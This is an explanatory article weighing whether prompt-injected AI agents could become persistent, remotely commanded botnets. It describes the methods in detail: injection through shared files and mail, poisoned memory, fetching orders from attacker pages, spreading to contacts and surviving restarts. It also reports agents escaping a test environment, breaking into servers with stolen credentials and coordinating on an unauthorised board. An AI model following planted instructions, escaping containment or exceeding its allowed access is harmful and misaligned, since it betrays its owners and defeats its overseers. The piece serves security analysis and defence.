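# Hijacked AI agents as persistent, remotely controlled infrastructure

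## Botnets and hijacked AI agents

A botnet is a group of compromised machines or programs that take orders from one operator, and each member of the group is a bot. The word combines "robot" and "network". *Botnet*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the operator as a criminal who breaks into several people's computers, takes control of each one and organises them into a network to manage remotely. The computers go on working, and their owners typically do not know they have been hijacked. The main uses listed by IEEE, the engineers' association, are sending spam, mining cryptocurrency, trying out stolen passwords and flooding a victim's website with traffic. According to Rapid7, a security company, a botnet called Cutwail could send up to 74 billion spam messages a day at its height.

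An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and often to memory and credentials, so that it can act for its owner, for example by answering mail, editing files, or writing and running programs. Since late 2024, security researchers have shown that an outsider can hijack such an agent and then send it new commands, much as a botnet operator does with a bot. Specialists disagree about whether attackers could control many agents this way, and for how long. The answer depends partly on what running a botnet requires.

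### What an operator needs

An operator needs four things: a way to capture bots, a channel for orders, persistence, and a network that survives when defenders act.

Botnet operators have to capture devices cheaply, because a single bot is usually worth little. IEEE lists phishing emails, malicious websites, unpatched software, and weak passwords on internet-exposed devices as the common routes.

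The channel for orders is called command and control, or C2. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, defines it as a computer from which attackers issue commands to infected devices. That definition is a little narrow, because the path the orders take matters, not the machine that issues them. A newly infected device contacts the channel to register and later reconnects to get instructions (each such contact is a check-in). The channel lets the operator switch from spam to extortion without reinfecting the devices, whereas malware without one can do only what its author programmed in advance.

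Persistence is the survival of the attacker's control over a single bot after a restart, a new session or an attempted clean-up. The fourth need applies to the network as a whole, and a botnet can meet one without the other. It may lose half its machines and still work, but it is useless once the operator can no longer reach its bots, even if they survive every restart. A takedown is a coordinated action to remove the operator's means of command. Rapid7 notes that a central command server is a single point of failure for a botnet if the authorities seize the server. Some operators have therefore avoided central servers. The Storm botnet of 2007 and 2008, for example, was peer-to-peer, meaning that its bots passed orders among themselves.

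### What an AI agent consists of

In a request for information, NIST (2026) describes agent systems as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that equips the model with tools. The model reads and produces text, usually on the servers of a model provider, the company that runs it. The tools turn some of that text into actions, such as sending a message or running a command.

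Many agents also have a memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents that now run for days or weeks on end, of which OpenClaw is the best known. Their memory holds the owner's preferences, a history of past tasks, and standing instructions about how to behave. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so the software gives it parts of this memory at the start of each task. The agent can also edit the memory as it works, so anything it writes during one task may be included at the start of the next.

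A timer also starts such agents at set hours to check an inbox or watch a share price, and they notify the owner only if some condition is met. They have credentials, such as keys and logged-in accounts, that let them act in the owner's name. Zhang and colleagues assume that owners see little of what the agents do between notifications. The chat window hides most tool use, and few people check weeks of stored memory.

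Someone who infects an ordinary computer has to install a program that starts by itself, reaches the internet and carries out commands. An AI agent may already do all of this because its owner wanted it to. MITRE's *AI Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that agents often have tools that run commands and reach the internet, which makes them well suited to command and control (C2).

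### Why prompt injection works

Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that it treats them as orders. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one long stretch of text, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything that came before. Nothing in this process separates instructions from other material. If a company uses a model to score job applications and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may well do so.

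Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers found a remedy for SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently, and a programmer can force the two apart. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, so David C prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair the classic kind, but on his account they can only lower the odds and limit the damage with language models, and may never remove the risk entirely.

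Developers can still usefully lower the odds of a hijacking by training models to rank their own instructions above anything in outside text, labeling that text as external, or scanning it for attacks. David C puts more weight on conventional software that restricts what the agent can do, assuming that an attacker who gets in can do whatever the agent's tools can do. The argument concerns what anyone can guarantee about current models, not how often a particular attack works on a particular agent, which varies a good deal.

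An attacker can hijack an agent without having direct access to it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in a web page, document or message for an agent to read. A single planted page can affect every agent that reads it. The paper uses the name promptware for prompt injections that behave like malware and pass through several stages of an attack. Command and control (C2) is one of the later stages. According to the paper, it requires that the injected instructions already persist and that the agent fetch outside material that can contain new instructions.

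### An email assistant that serves an outsider

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes attacks that the security company demonstrated on ChatGPT when it was connected to a mailbox and could keep a memory. The report presents the attacks separately, but they fit together as a single scenario.

An attacker can capture an AI assistant by putting instructions in a file that the owner shares with the assistant, if the assistant then follows them. The owner need not be any more careless than someone who opens an attachment.

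A single file, shared once, can change the assistant's memory, among other effects. The attacker's instructions then persist even after the owner closes the conversation and starts a new one the next day.

From then on, the assistant reads a message from the attacker before it answers the owner, and does what the message asks. In the demonstration, it leaked private data. Since the attacker can send a different message later, this looks like a channel for orders, and the assistant's reading of the mail looks like a bot checking in. Brodt and colleagues include the same work in a table of 36 studies and incidents, and credit it with persistence and spreading but not with command and control (C2), which they credit to only two of the 36. Whether an agent that reads the attacker's mail is under C2 depends partly on the definition, and so does any count of such cases.

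Radware also had the assistant pass on email addresses from the owner's inbox. The attacker's own server could then send the same malicious message to those addresses, repeating the capture with new victims.

As for the fourth need, Radware reported the flaws to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. An attacker who had found them first would have had at least those 81 days to use them. But because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, the company could fix the flaws for everybody without asking hundreds of millions of users to install anything. The victims of a botnet of home computers share no central point where a fix could be applied. The demonstration was run by researchers who wanted the flaws fixed, so it does not show what a determined operator would have done next.

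Other tests each cover only one requirement of a botnet. Zhang and colleagues tested persistence by sending agents one email each to plant a false memory. They counted a success only if the agent stored the falsehood, gave the owner no sign of it, and later acted on it in a new session. Over 56 test cases, this worked 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with the model GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and the model Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high for a single email whose sender gets no reply. But the attacker had no channel for remote control, so the false memory had to be chosen beforehand, and the attacker could try to change it only by sending another email.

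Restarting a hijacked agent seems to offer little protection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of AgentWorm, an experimental worm that researchers ran against OpenClaw on an isolated network. Once the attacker's instructions had become part of what the agent loads at start-up, they survived five restarts in all 90 trials. The tests also showed that a filter could block the harmful command without removing the instructions. A defender who looked only for damage would then miss the infection, and the agent could still infect others.

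### Five situations that look alike

News reports and research papers use the words "agent" and "botnet" together for quite different events. Asking who gives the orders and what carries them out helps to tell these events apart.

The central case is a hijacked agent, which belongs to one party but carries out an outside attacker's orders. The email assistant is an example. MITRE describes the same pattern, in which the attacker alters the agent's behaviour by prompt injection, uses its tools to fetch and execute commands, and keeps control by changing its configuration or memory. The agent's own model interprets the orders and works out how to fulfil them, so the attacker depends on that model continuing to comply. An agent that an attacker misleads once and never contacts again is not a bot, even if it has done its owner serious harm, because nobody commands it afterwards.

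An attacker can also use an agent only to install an ordinary bot on the computer where the agent runs. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this route on popular coding assistants and personal agents. The agent reads malicious content and installs the bot, a conventional program that communicates directly with its operator. The bot would keep running if the owner deleted the agent or the model provider closed the account. The test is still closely relevant to agents that are themselves kept under remote control, because the agent is hijacked in the same way and an attacker could both keep control of it and install the bot.

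Intruders sometimes want only the model. Using someone else's model server or account without permission, at the owner's expense, is called LLMjacking. Many people and companies host their own models, and some leave their servers open to the internet. Sysdig, a security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. On 12 June 2026 Sysdig observed an intruder using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports three such operators between March and May 2026, caught on decoy servers that the researchers had put online. Two were running automated tools for breaking into systems, and the third was using a coding agent to reverse-engineer websites.

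In these cases the victim's server answers the intruder's requests and the victim pays for the electricity. The agent, if there is one, belongs to the intruder and runs somewhere else. So LLMjacking is good evidence that attackers want other people's AI capacity and know how to use it. It is weaker evidence about lasting control, since an open server accepts requests from anyone and the attacker doesn't need to plant anything in it. The owner can end the access by closing the server to outsiders.

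Criminals may use their own AI agents to run botnets. Trend Micro found someone controlling eight computers at a dental clinic through a coding agent. The agent was working for its own user to control ordinary infected computers, so this was not a hijacking, but the case shows that running a small botnet now takes less skill than it did.

Agents may also misbehave without an outside attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a public wiki. No outsider was writing the orders, but in a network log this could pass for command and control (C2), because machines were returning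 to a shared page and acting on what they found. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the test environment's security was extremely lax. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited the Hugging Face break-in when he warned in September 2026 of a botnet run by AI. Investigators looking for an operator behind the break-in would have found only OpenAI, which was also the only party able to switch the agents off.

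## The case that hijacked agents will form lasting botnets

People who expect hijacked agents to form lasting botnets argue that attackers will keep getting in because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Agents now keep memories, run unattended and hold credentials, so an attacker who gets in can stay. Agents can also carry out almost any kind of order, which makes a hijacked agent more useful to a botnet operator than a hijacked camera. Proponents therefore expect operators to target agents.

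### From prompt injection to a useful bot

Much of this argument comes from Brodt and colleagues, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, who wrote the promptware paper. In an essay for Lawfare, a law and security site, they argue, much as David C. does, that nobody can fix prompt injection in current models and that defenders should assume attackers will get in. Making hijackings less likely does not refute the argument, because it requires only that some attacks succeed.

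Hijacking an agent is of limited use to an attacker if control ends with the conversation. Brodt and colleagues describe two ways control can last. The attacker's instructions may sit in an email, document or calendar entry and take effect whenever the agent happens to look that item up, which they call probabilistic reactivation. Or the instructions may sit in the agent's long-term memory, which the software supplies to the model in every new conversation. They call this reactivation guaranteed, although memory guarantees only that the model will see the instructions again, not that it will follow them.

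The owner may also see no reason to intervene. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI system running on outside hardware could be safe from shutdown because the people paying for it "just don't know that you're there". He was talking about AI that had escaped its developer, but the owner of a hijacked agent is in much the same position, paying for a service that still appears to work.

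Agents differ most from older bots in their ability to follow general orders. To make an ordinary botnet do something its program doesn't cover, someone has to write new code and send it to the bots. An agent can take an order in plain language and work out the steps with whatever tools it has. Injected instructions can also make the agent examine its surroundings and choose what to do next, so the attacker doesn't need to know beforehand what kind of system the instructions will reach.

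Cameras are a fair comparison because so many current bots are cameras. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, with German and Canadian police, acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese column on the botnet debate. One camera can do little harm alone, but it becomes useful to an operator when it joins hundreds of thousands of others in flooding a website with traffic. An agent may be able to read its owner's mail, write software for the owner's employer or spend money, so an operator might profit from a few hundred agents.

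A hijacked agent's extra value to an attacker depends on what its owner lets it do. In one demonstration, researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant open a video call and stream the victim, which an assistant that could only summarise the calendar could not have done.

### What the thirty-six cases contain

A kill chain is a list of the steps in an attack, which defenders draw up so that they can try to break it at any point. Brodt and colleagues propose one with seven stages for promptware. They then go through 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and record which stages each one reached. Adding up the entries in their table gives these totals:

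| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected instructions reach the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or its developer forbids | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model surveys the tools and data within its reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions outlast a single exchange | 17 |
| Command and control (C2) | The attacker can send new orders | 2 |
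| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues stress how many cases crossed four or more stages, but they report the number inconsistently. The February 2026 version of their paper gives at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, while the detailed table yields 22. The 15 matches the cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone, so 22 is the best figure. Of those 22 cases, thirteen reached four stages, nine reached five, and none went further.

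The finding that 22 of 36 attacks reached four of the seven stages is better read as meaning that 22 attacks did something beyond breaking in and causing harm once. Every case includes initial access and some result, and all but three include privilege escalation, so in practice a case reached four stages by adding any one of the remaining four, most often persistence.

The count has risen from none of three cases in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since. Brodt and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks are maturing. They may be right, but they picked prominent cases rather than drawing a sample, so the rise could equally reflect researchers attempting more ambitious tests on products that had gained more features.

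Persistence is well supported. The table lists 17 cases, though the text implies 18. In nine of the 17, the instructions were stored in material that the agent might or might not retrieve. Six used a stronger kind of persistence that needs no retrieval. Of the remaining two, one kept its instructions in a code repository and the other lasted only for a single session.

Remote control is much rarer. In October 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it fetch new instructions from a web page he could edit. In January 2026 the security company Varonis showed that an attack named Reprompt could make Microsoft's Copilot repeatedly collect new prompts from an attacker's server. Reprompt lasted only for a session, so Rehberger's is the only one of the 36 attacks in which an outsider could keep sending new orders to an assistant after its owner had started a new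 conversation. Neither attack spread to other victims.

In several other cases, attackers did establish C2, but through ordinary malware that the agent had installed. Spira and colleagues later tested this route. Brodt and colleagues leave these cases out of their count because the attackers used the agent only to get in. Researchers have since returned to C2 that runs through the agent itself, notably in Agent Commander and the Zombie Agents experiment.

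Brodt and colleagues do not separate demonstrations from crimes, but their references allow a rough split. Thirty-four of the 36 cases are disclosures by researchers or security companies. Another is *The Guardian*'s testing of ChatGPT's search tool, and its reference mentions a cryptocurrency theft that used hidden text. The last is Freysa, a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI agent to hand over the money it was guarding. Someone succeeded on the 482nd attempt and took about $47,000. So at most two cases involved a real loss of money, and neither had persistence or C2.

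### Amodei's warning and what carries over

The best-known warning about an AI botnet concerns misaligned agents, whose aims depart from what their developers intended, rather than hijacked ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and feared that 6 to 12 months later such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

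In that scenario, the agents operate the botnet themselves, without an outsider capturing them, and the bots are the computers they break into. In a botnet of hijacked agents, a person would command the agents, which would be the bots. Evidence for one scenario is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

The break-in is good evidence that agents can pursue a broad goal against real systems for days, which the claim about general orders requires. It also showed that large numbers of them can coordinate through a simple shared channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days spent examining the incident at OpenAI, describes agents using an unauthorised message board to organise the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking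 incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An operator who hijacked agents this capable would not have to plan each step for them.

The incident provides little evidence about capture, though, because nobody had to trick these agents into serving a stranger or keep them obedient while an owner used them for something else. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, also points out that the agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers (filters that look for dangerous activity) switched off. An agent in an office would normally face more obstacles.

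Anthropic expanded on the warning in October with experiments on self-replicating models. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that medium-sized models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could already do many of the separate tasks required for self-replication. They struggled to complete the whole process reliably, but Anthropic got replication to work across a simplified test network. The company estimated that such models could become able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It suggested they could get computing power by hijacking cheap internet-connected devices, and warned that "there's no centralized point to shut off".

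Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, agreed that AI spreading across many devices without a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it was reasonable to consider the possibility but cautioned against treating it as a prediction.

Hijacked agents would lack a central off switch only if the model ran on captured hardware. Most would still call a model provider, which could refuse to serve them. This part of the warning therefore applies to agents whose owners host the model themselves, and hardly at all to an assistant such as ChatGPT.

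Some security practitioners agreed with Amodei about how much damage swarms could do. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today" and could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, said that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

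Both points apply to hijacked agents too, since the damage does not depend on who gave the orders. Nelson's especially supports the case for botnets. Hijacked agents will sometimes ignore an order or get it wrong, but an operator with thousands of them could tolerate that, much as a spammer tolerates undelivered mail. Neither addresses how long control would last. A swarm that got into a few big software providers could do billions in damage over a weekend and lose access to every machine immediately afterward.

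### Demonstrations and campaigns

Nearly all of the 36 cases are demonstrations, so it's reasonable to question whether they are evidence about real campaigns. A researcher's attack only has to work on a test account, whereas a botnet operator's has to work on large numbers of strangers' agents and keep working after vendors notice.

People who hold this view reply that many of the tests used products that the public also uses, such as ChatGPT and Google's assistant, so a criminal could have found the same flaws. In their Lawfare essay, Brodt and colleagues write that the kill chain "was already demonstrated" and give two examples, the calendar invitation and a worm that spread between email assistants. They acknowledge that neither included C2. The two attacks are decent evidence for persistence and some spreading, but the evidence for a botnet's remote control has to come from the two cases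 in the table.

They also argue that when vendors update their models and filters, particular tricks stop working but the underlying weakness remains. Defenders have also concentrated on keeping attackers out. In their review of countermeasures, Brodt and colleagues found only three that act against C2, three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. Every measure that prevented an attack, rather than just making it less likely, made the agent significantly less useful. Owners who bought an agent to save time may not accept that, and if they don't, attackers will keep finding agents they can keep control of.

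Small organisations may be slower still. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch software and build defences. A flaw could last a long time in software that these organisations have to update themselves, though not where a large provider fixes it centrally.

As for motive, criminals and state-backed hackers already use agents. Sabin reports that researchers at Google and Anthropic had just described several new cases of both groups automating their attacks with swarms of agents. These cases show that attackers can direct many agents at once. However, the attackers used their own agents, which suggests that someone who can run a swarm has less need to hijack other people's.

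This evidence makes a strong case for preparing now, because defenders who wait for the first criminal botnet of agents may learn only then that nobody can evict its operator. It makes a weaker case that such botnets will form and last. For that to happen, a single operator would have to control many agents at once and replace the ones that vendors and owners recover. The closest of the 36 cases is one researcher giving ChatGPT orders through an editable web page.

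## The case that attackers' control will be weak or short-lived

Sceptics give two main reasons to doubt that attackers could control AI agents for long. One is that an agent depends on an expensive model, and whoever runs the model can switch it off. The other is that attackers will use agents only to get into a computer, and will then install ordinary malware that defenders already know how to handle. Most of these sceptics were not discussing hijacked agents, so their arguments may or may not apply when the victim owns the agent and pays for its model.

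### Models and computing power as a leash

Responding to Amodei's warning, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the computing power to run it, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A traditional botnet costs its operator little to keep going, because the infected devices do the work at their owners' expense. If attackers rent a commercial model for their agents, the provider can watch what the agents do and cut them off. If they use an open model, which anyone can download, no provider can cut them off, but they have to pay for the computing.

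Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has described cases in which malicious users switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The safeguards evidently hindered these users but did not make them give up.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, estimates the cost of an AI-run attack in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay on his own site, MalwareTech. He uses a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute set Anthropic's model Mythos Preview against a simulated company network with no defenders. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins estimates that each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and remarks that a criminal could hire several people for that. These figures come from one model whose results were still improving as its budget grew, so they may not hold for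 long.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the smartest current models need massive data centres and that very few places could host one. Thickstun would take the fear of an AI takeover more seriously if there were even theoretical evidence that such a model could copy itself to other systems. Anthropic's October experiments on self-replication have since provided some such evidence, though only for smaller models.

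Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, objected to the scale of Amodei's scenario, saying that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. But different networks can depend on the same supplier. Ortutay recalls that one security company's faulty update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices around the world.

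Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He said anyone can invent such plots "if you don't have to show your predicates", meaning the steps from idea to reality. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which has little about how agents would get from breaking into one company to controlling the internet.

Lee argues in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that current defences do not suit attacks like the one a Chinese state-sponsored group ran with Claude against about 30 US targets. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in that campaign, according to *AI-powered threats*, a report from the security company Red Canary. The campaign also illustrates a limit on attackers' control, because the group relied on a commercial model whose provider, Anthropic, detected and disrupted the operation.

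### When the victim pays

Lee, Dhamani, Notch and Thickstun were discussing runaway swarms or something close to them, and Hutchins was discussing attackers who run their own AI. The owner of a hijacked agent has already arranged and paid for the model, so Lee's point about cost mostly fails. Thickstun's point about data centres doesn't apply either, because the agent keeps calling the model where it already runs and no one needs to move it.

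Attackers may be able to avoid the cost in other ways. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the security company Symantec has found an attack agent that hijacks other people's models. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe an experimental worm that runs open models on the machines it infects.

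Cost could still limit an operator if the owner notices the bill. Hutchins estimated that a serious attack cost several thousand dollars, and most owners would notice an extra charge of that size. Sending spam or copying a mailbox would presumably cost far less.

The argument that providers can cut agents off holds up better. Thickstun observes that few places can host the best models, which makes this a stronger check on agents that use them. But the decision is harder when an agent has been hijacked. A provider can close an attacker's own account without hurting anyone else, while closing a hijacked agent's account would also stop the work of the paying customer who owns it. Fixing the product instead, as OpenAI did after Radware's report, avoids this problem but can take months.

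Neither half of Lee's argument applies to an agent whose owner hosts the model, because no provider is watching it and the attacker isn't paying. This is the biggest gap in the argument. Its importance depends on how many self-hosted models run agents with useful tools and credentials, which a count of exposed model servers does not measure.

Dhamani's objection is much weaker for smaller targets. An operator who wants a few hundred mailboxes doesn't need to take over the internet, and the variety of the world's networks does little to protect people who all use the same assistant. Dhamani is still right to ask what control means in practice. For a botnet of hijacked agents, the question is how many still carry out the operator's orders a week or a month later.

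Researchers demonstrated most of Notch's missing steps separately in the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, but never all together. A narrower objection remains, because nobody in those cases showed that one operator could keep control of a large, changing group of hijacked agents.

### A new way in for ordinary malware

The second sceptical argument is that an attacker has little reason to keep using an agent after hijacking it through prompt injection. If the agent can run programs on its owner's computer, the attacker can have it install a conventional bot, which follows orders exactly, whereas a model might refuse or misunderstand them. On this view, hijacking an agent is one more way to infect a computer, like a malicious attachment.

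Much of the reasoning comes from Hutchins, although the essay is about attackers who use AI themselves rather than hijack other people's agents. Hutchins calls generative AI one of the slowest forms of automation and says that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Criminals choose whatever is cheap and good enough, and they can already buy malware, phishing and access to company networks as services. Hutchins also complains that AI attacks get far more attention than they deserve. "The first AI-powered ransomware", which made news for weeks, turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack.

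Botnets grew huge without AI. Emotet had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021. It took over victims' email accounts and wrote to their contacts, and later versions replied to messages the victims had not yet answered. An agent with access to a mailbox could do this too, but Emotet shows that an operator doesn't need one. "With malware, volume has never been the issue," Hutchins says in an interview reported by Scholes (2026) in *AI malware*.

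Hutchins is equally confident that familiar defences work. Even attackers who exploit an unknown flaw "still land on infrastructure you control", he argues, and defenders can try to detect whatever they do next. He recommends limiting what each account can do, separating parts of a network, and automatically isolating a computer after certain alerts.

Several other security specialists hold similar views:

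- Red Canary expects "minimal changes to how threats present themselves" and calls their detection business as usual. The second most common threat it detected in 2025 was a working AI chatbot that ran hidden commands in the background, which is an old trick with a new lure.
- Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is speeding up attacks without inventing new types.
- Wüest (2025), in a conference talk on malware that uses AI to rewrite itself, concluded that tools which judge programs by their behaviour and reputation still catch it.
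- Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, studied incidents in which AI agents targeted government websites during tests. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, quotes Cable calling the hacks "quite rudimentary" and saying that defenders have known about such weaknesses for decades.

These views overlap and are not all independent. Hutchins works for Expel, where Notch is chief technology officer. Expel, Red Canary and Sophos all sell conventional security services.

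An attempted attack in October 2026 fits the argument well because the attacker tried to use someone's agent to deliver ordinary malware, much as Spira and colleagues did in their tests. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes finding planted instructions for AI coding agents on a customer's computer. According to Marc David (2026), a security engineer, the instructions were to install a software package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the instructions had got there. This is a single failed attempt, however, and the company that reported it sells protection.

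Some attackers do find agents useful after they have broken in. Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, told Scholes about attackers who installed OpenClaw on victims' systems and used it to run commands. These agents belonged to the attackers, so they weren't hijacked. But attackers who go to the trouble of installing an agent to control a computer might also keep using one that is already there.

### Familiar defences and hijacked agents

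Of these sources, only Red Canary applies the argument directly to hijacked agents. It says in its guidance that protecting AI workflows is similar to protecting any other identity, meaning an account or program with its own permissions. The main measures are strict control over which tools the agent may use and checks on its inputs.

The argument that attackers' control will be weak or short-lived is strongest when the agent runs on the owner's computer and the attacker uses it to install a bot. Security software can then detect the new program, and the owner can disconnect the computer. Defenders also have long experience removing bots.

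The argument is weaker when the attacker wants something the agent can already reach. Radware's attack on ChatGPT, for example, put no malware on the owner's computer. Hutchins's advice to automatically isolate a computer relies on alerts that ordinary work rarely sets off, such as those for attempts to copy stored passwords. Reading and sending mail sets off no such alert, because the owner wants the assistant to do it. Wüest noted that malware that calls an AI model produces noisy network traffic, but an agent already calls its model all day as part of its normal work.

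Red Canary acknowledges in its analysis of threats to AI infrastructure that detection is difficult because the same malicious prompt can lead an agent to take different actions depending on the tools available. The workflow guidance adds that investigators need a lot of context to tell an attacker's use of an account from the real user's.

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 needed no human direction, which also weakens part of Hutchins's case. Three months earlier, Hutchins had said that language models cannot truly reason and that an attack from start to finish still needs human direction. A hijacked agent may therefore offer an operator more than a conventional bot does.

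The argument gives good reason to expect that many operators won't bother to keep control of agents, but it doesn't show that they would quickly lose control of the infected computers. If a conventional bot replaces the hijacked agent, the attacker may keep the computer for as long as botnet operators usually do, which can be years. Hutchins notes that WannaCry is still spreading on its own, and says that attackers were winning before AI arrived. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges, while many organisations take days to respond to an alert. Some organisations clean the infected computer but leave stolen passwords working, so the attacker can come back.

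### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that attackers will hijack some agents. Their disagreement about what happens next comes down to six questions of fact:

- Who pays to run the agents? If operators can reliably leave the bill with their victims, the cost half of Lee's leash disappears. If owners notice unusual charges, some of it remains.
- Can defenders seize the command channel? Defenders could cut hijacked agents off by removing the source of their orders, unless the operator can easily replace it or it is part of a service that many other people need.
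- Do hijacked agents keep obeying? A conventional bot runs the same code every time. A model may ignore an order, misunderstand it or respond differently after an update.
- Can defenders see them? Hutchins expects an attacker's actions to give the attacker away. That is less likely when the agent does the same things for its owner every day.
- Do takedowns last? After a provider fixes one flaw, an operator who finds another way to inject instructions could capture the same agents again.
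- Do owners clean up? They first have to learn that something is wrong. Then they have to remove the attacker's instructions from the agent's memory, replace any stolen credentials and check whether the agent has installed a conventional bot.

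## What attackers have captured so far, and who pays to run it

Criminals have already stolen a great deal of model time and published hundreds of malicious add-ons for agents, but investigators have not yet published a case in which a criminal hijacked many agents and kept sending them orders. The recorded incidents are still relevant to the dispute because they show what attackers want from other people's AI and how much of the bill victims pay.

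### An attack agent built to run on stolen models

The most elaborate case comes from the security company Symantec, which was running a honeypot (a decoy for attackers) that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent mistook it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to look for new targets, break into websites built with common software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. It had about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet, and according to Poireault it was also supposed to reinfect systems it had already compromised. A day later, a second request from another address contained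 a script for installing mining software, apparently written for camera servers.

In this form of LLMjacking, one victim's account provides the model that does the planning, and other victims' infected machines would make up an ordinary botnet. In theory, this avoids both halves of Lee's leash, because the first victim pays for the model and a provider that notices the abuse finds that victim's account rather than the attacker's.

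Nobody outside the operation knows whether it worked. The honeypot didn't carry out any of the instructions, so Symantec could not see whether a real model would have obeyed them, how many models or machines the agent had captured elsewhere, or who was behind it. The 100,000 steps are a limit the operators set, not the number the agent took. Poireault reports that, according to Symantec's researchers, none of the methods was new, but combining them in one self-directed agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

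The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files, and there is no evidence linking them to this agent. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) breaks down the traffic in a similar experiment by Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection. Its 14 decoy model servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked which models a server had or whether it was working. About 630 addresses (6%) used a model without permission, and a single client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times. Hundreds of thousands of "attacks" may therefore involve only a few hundred parties who actually want to use a model.

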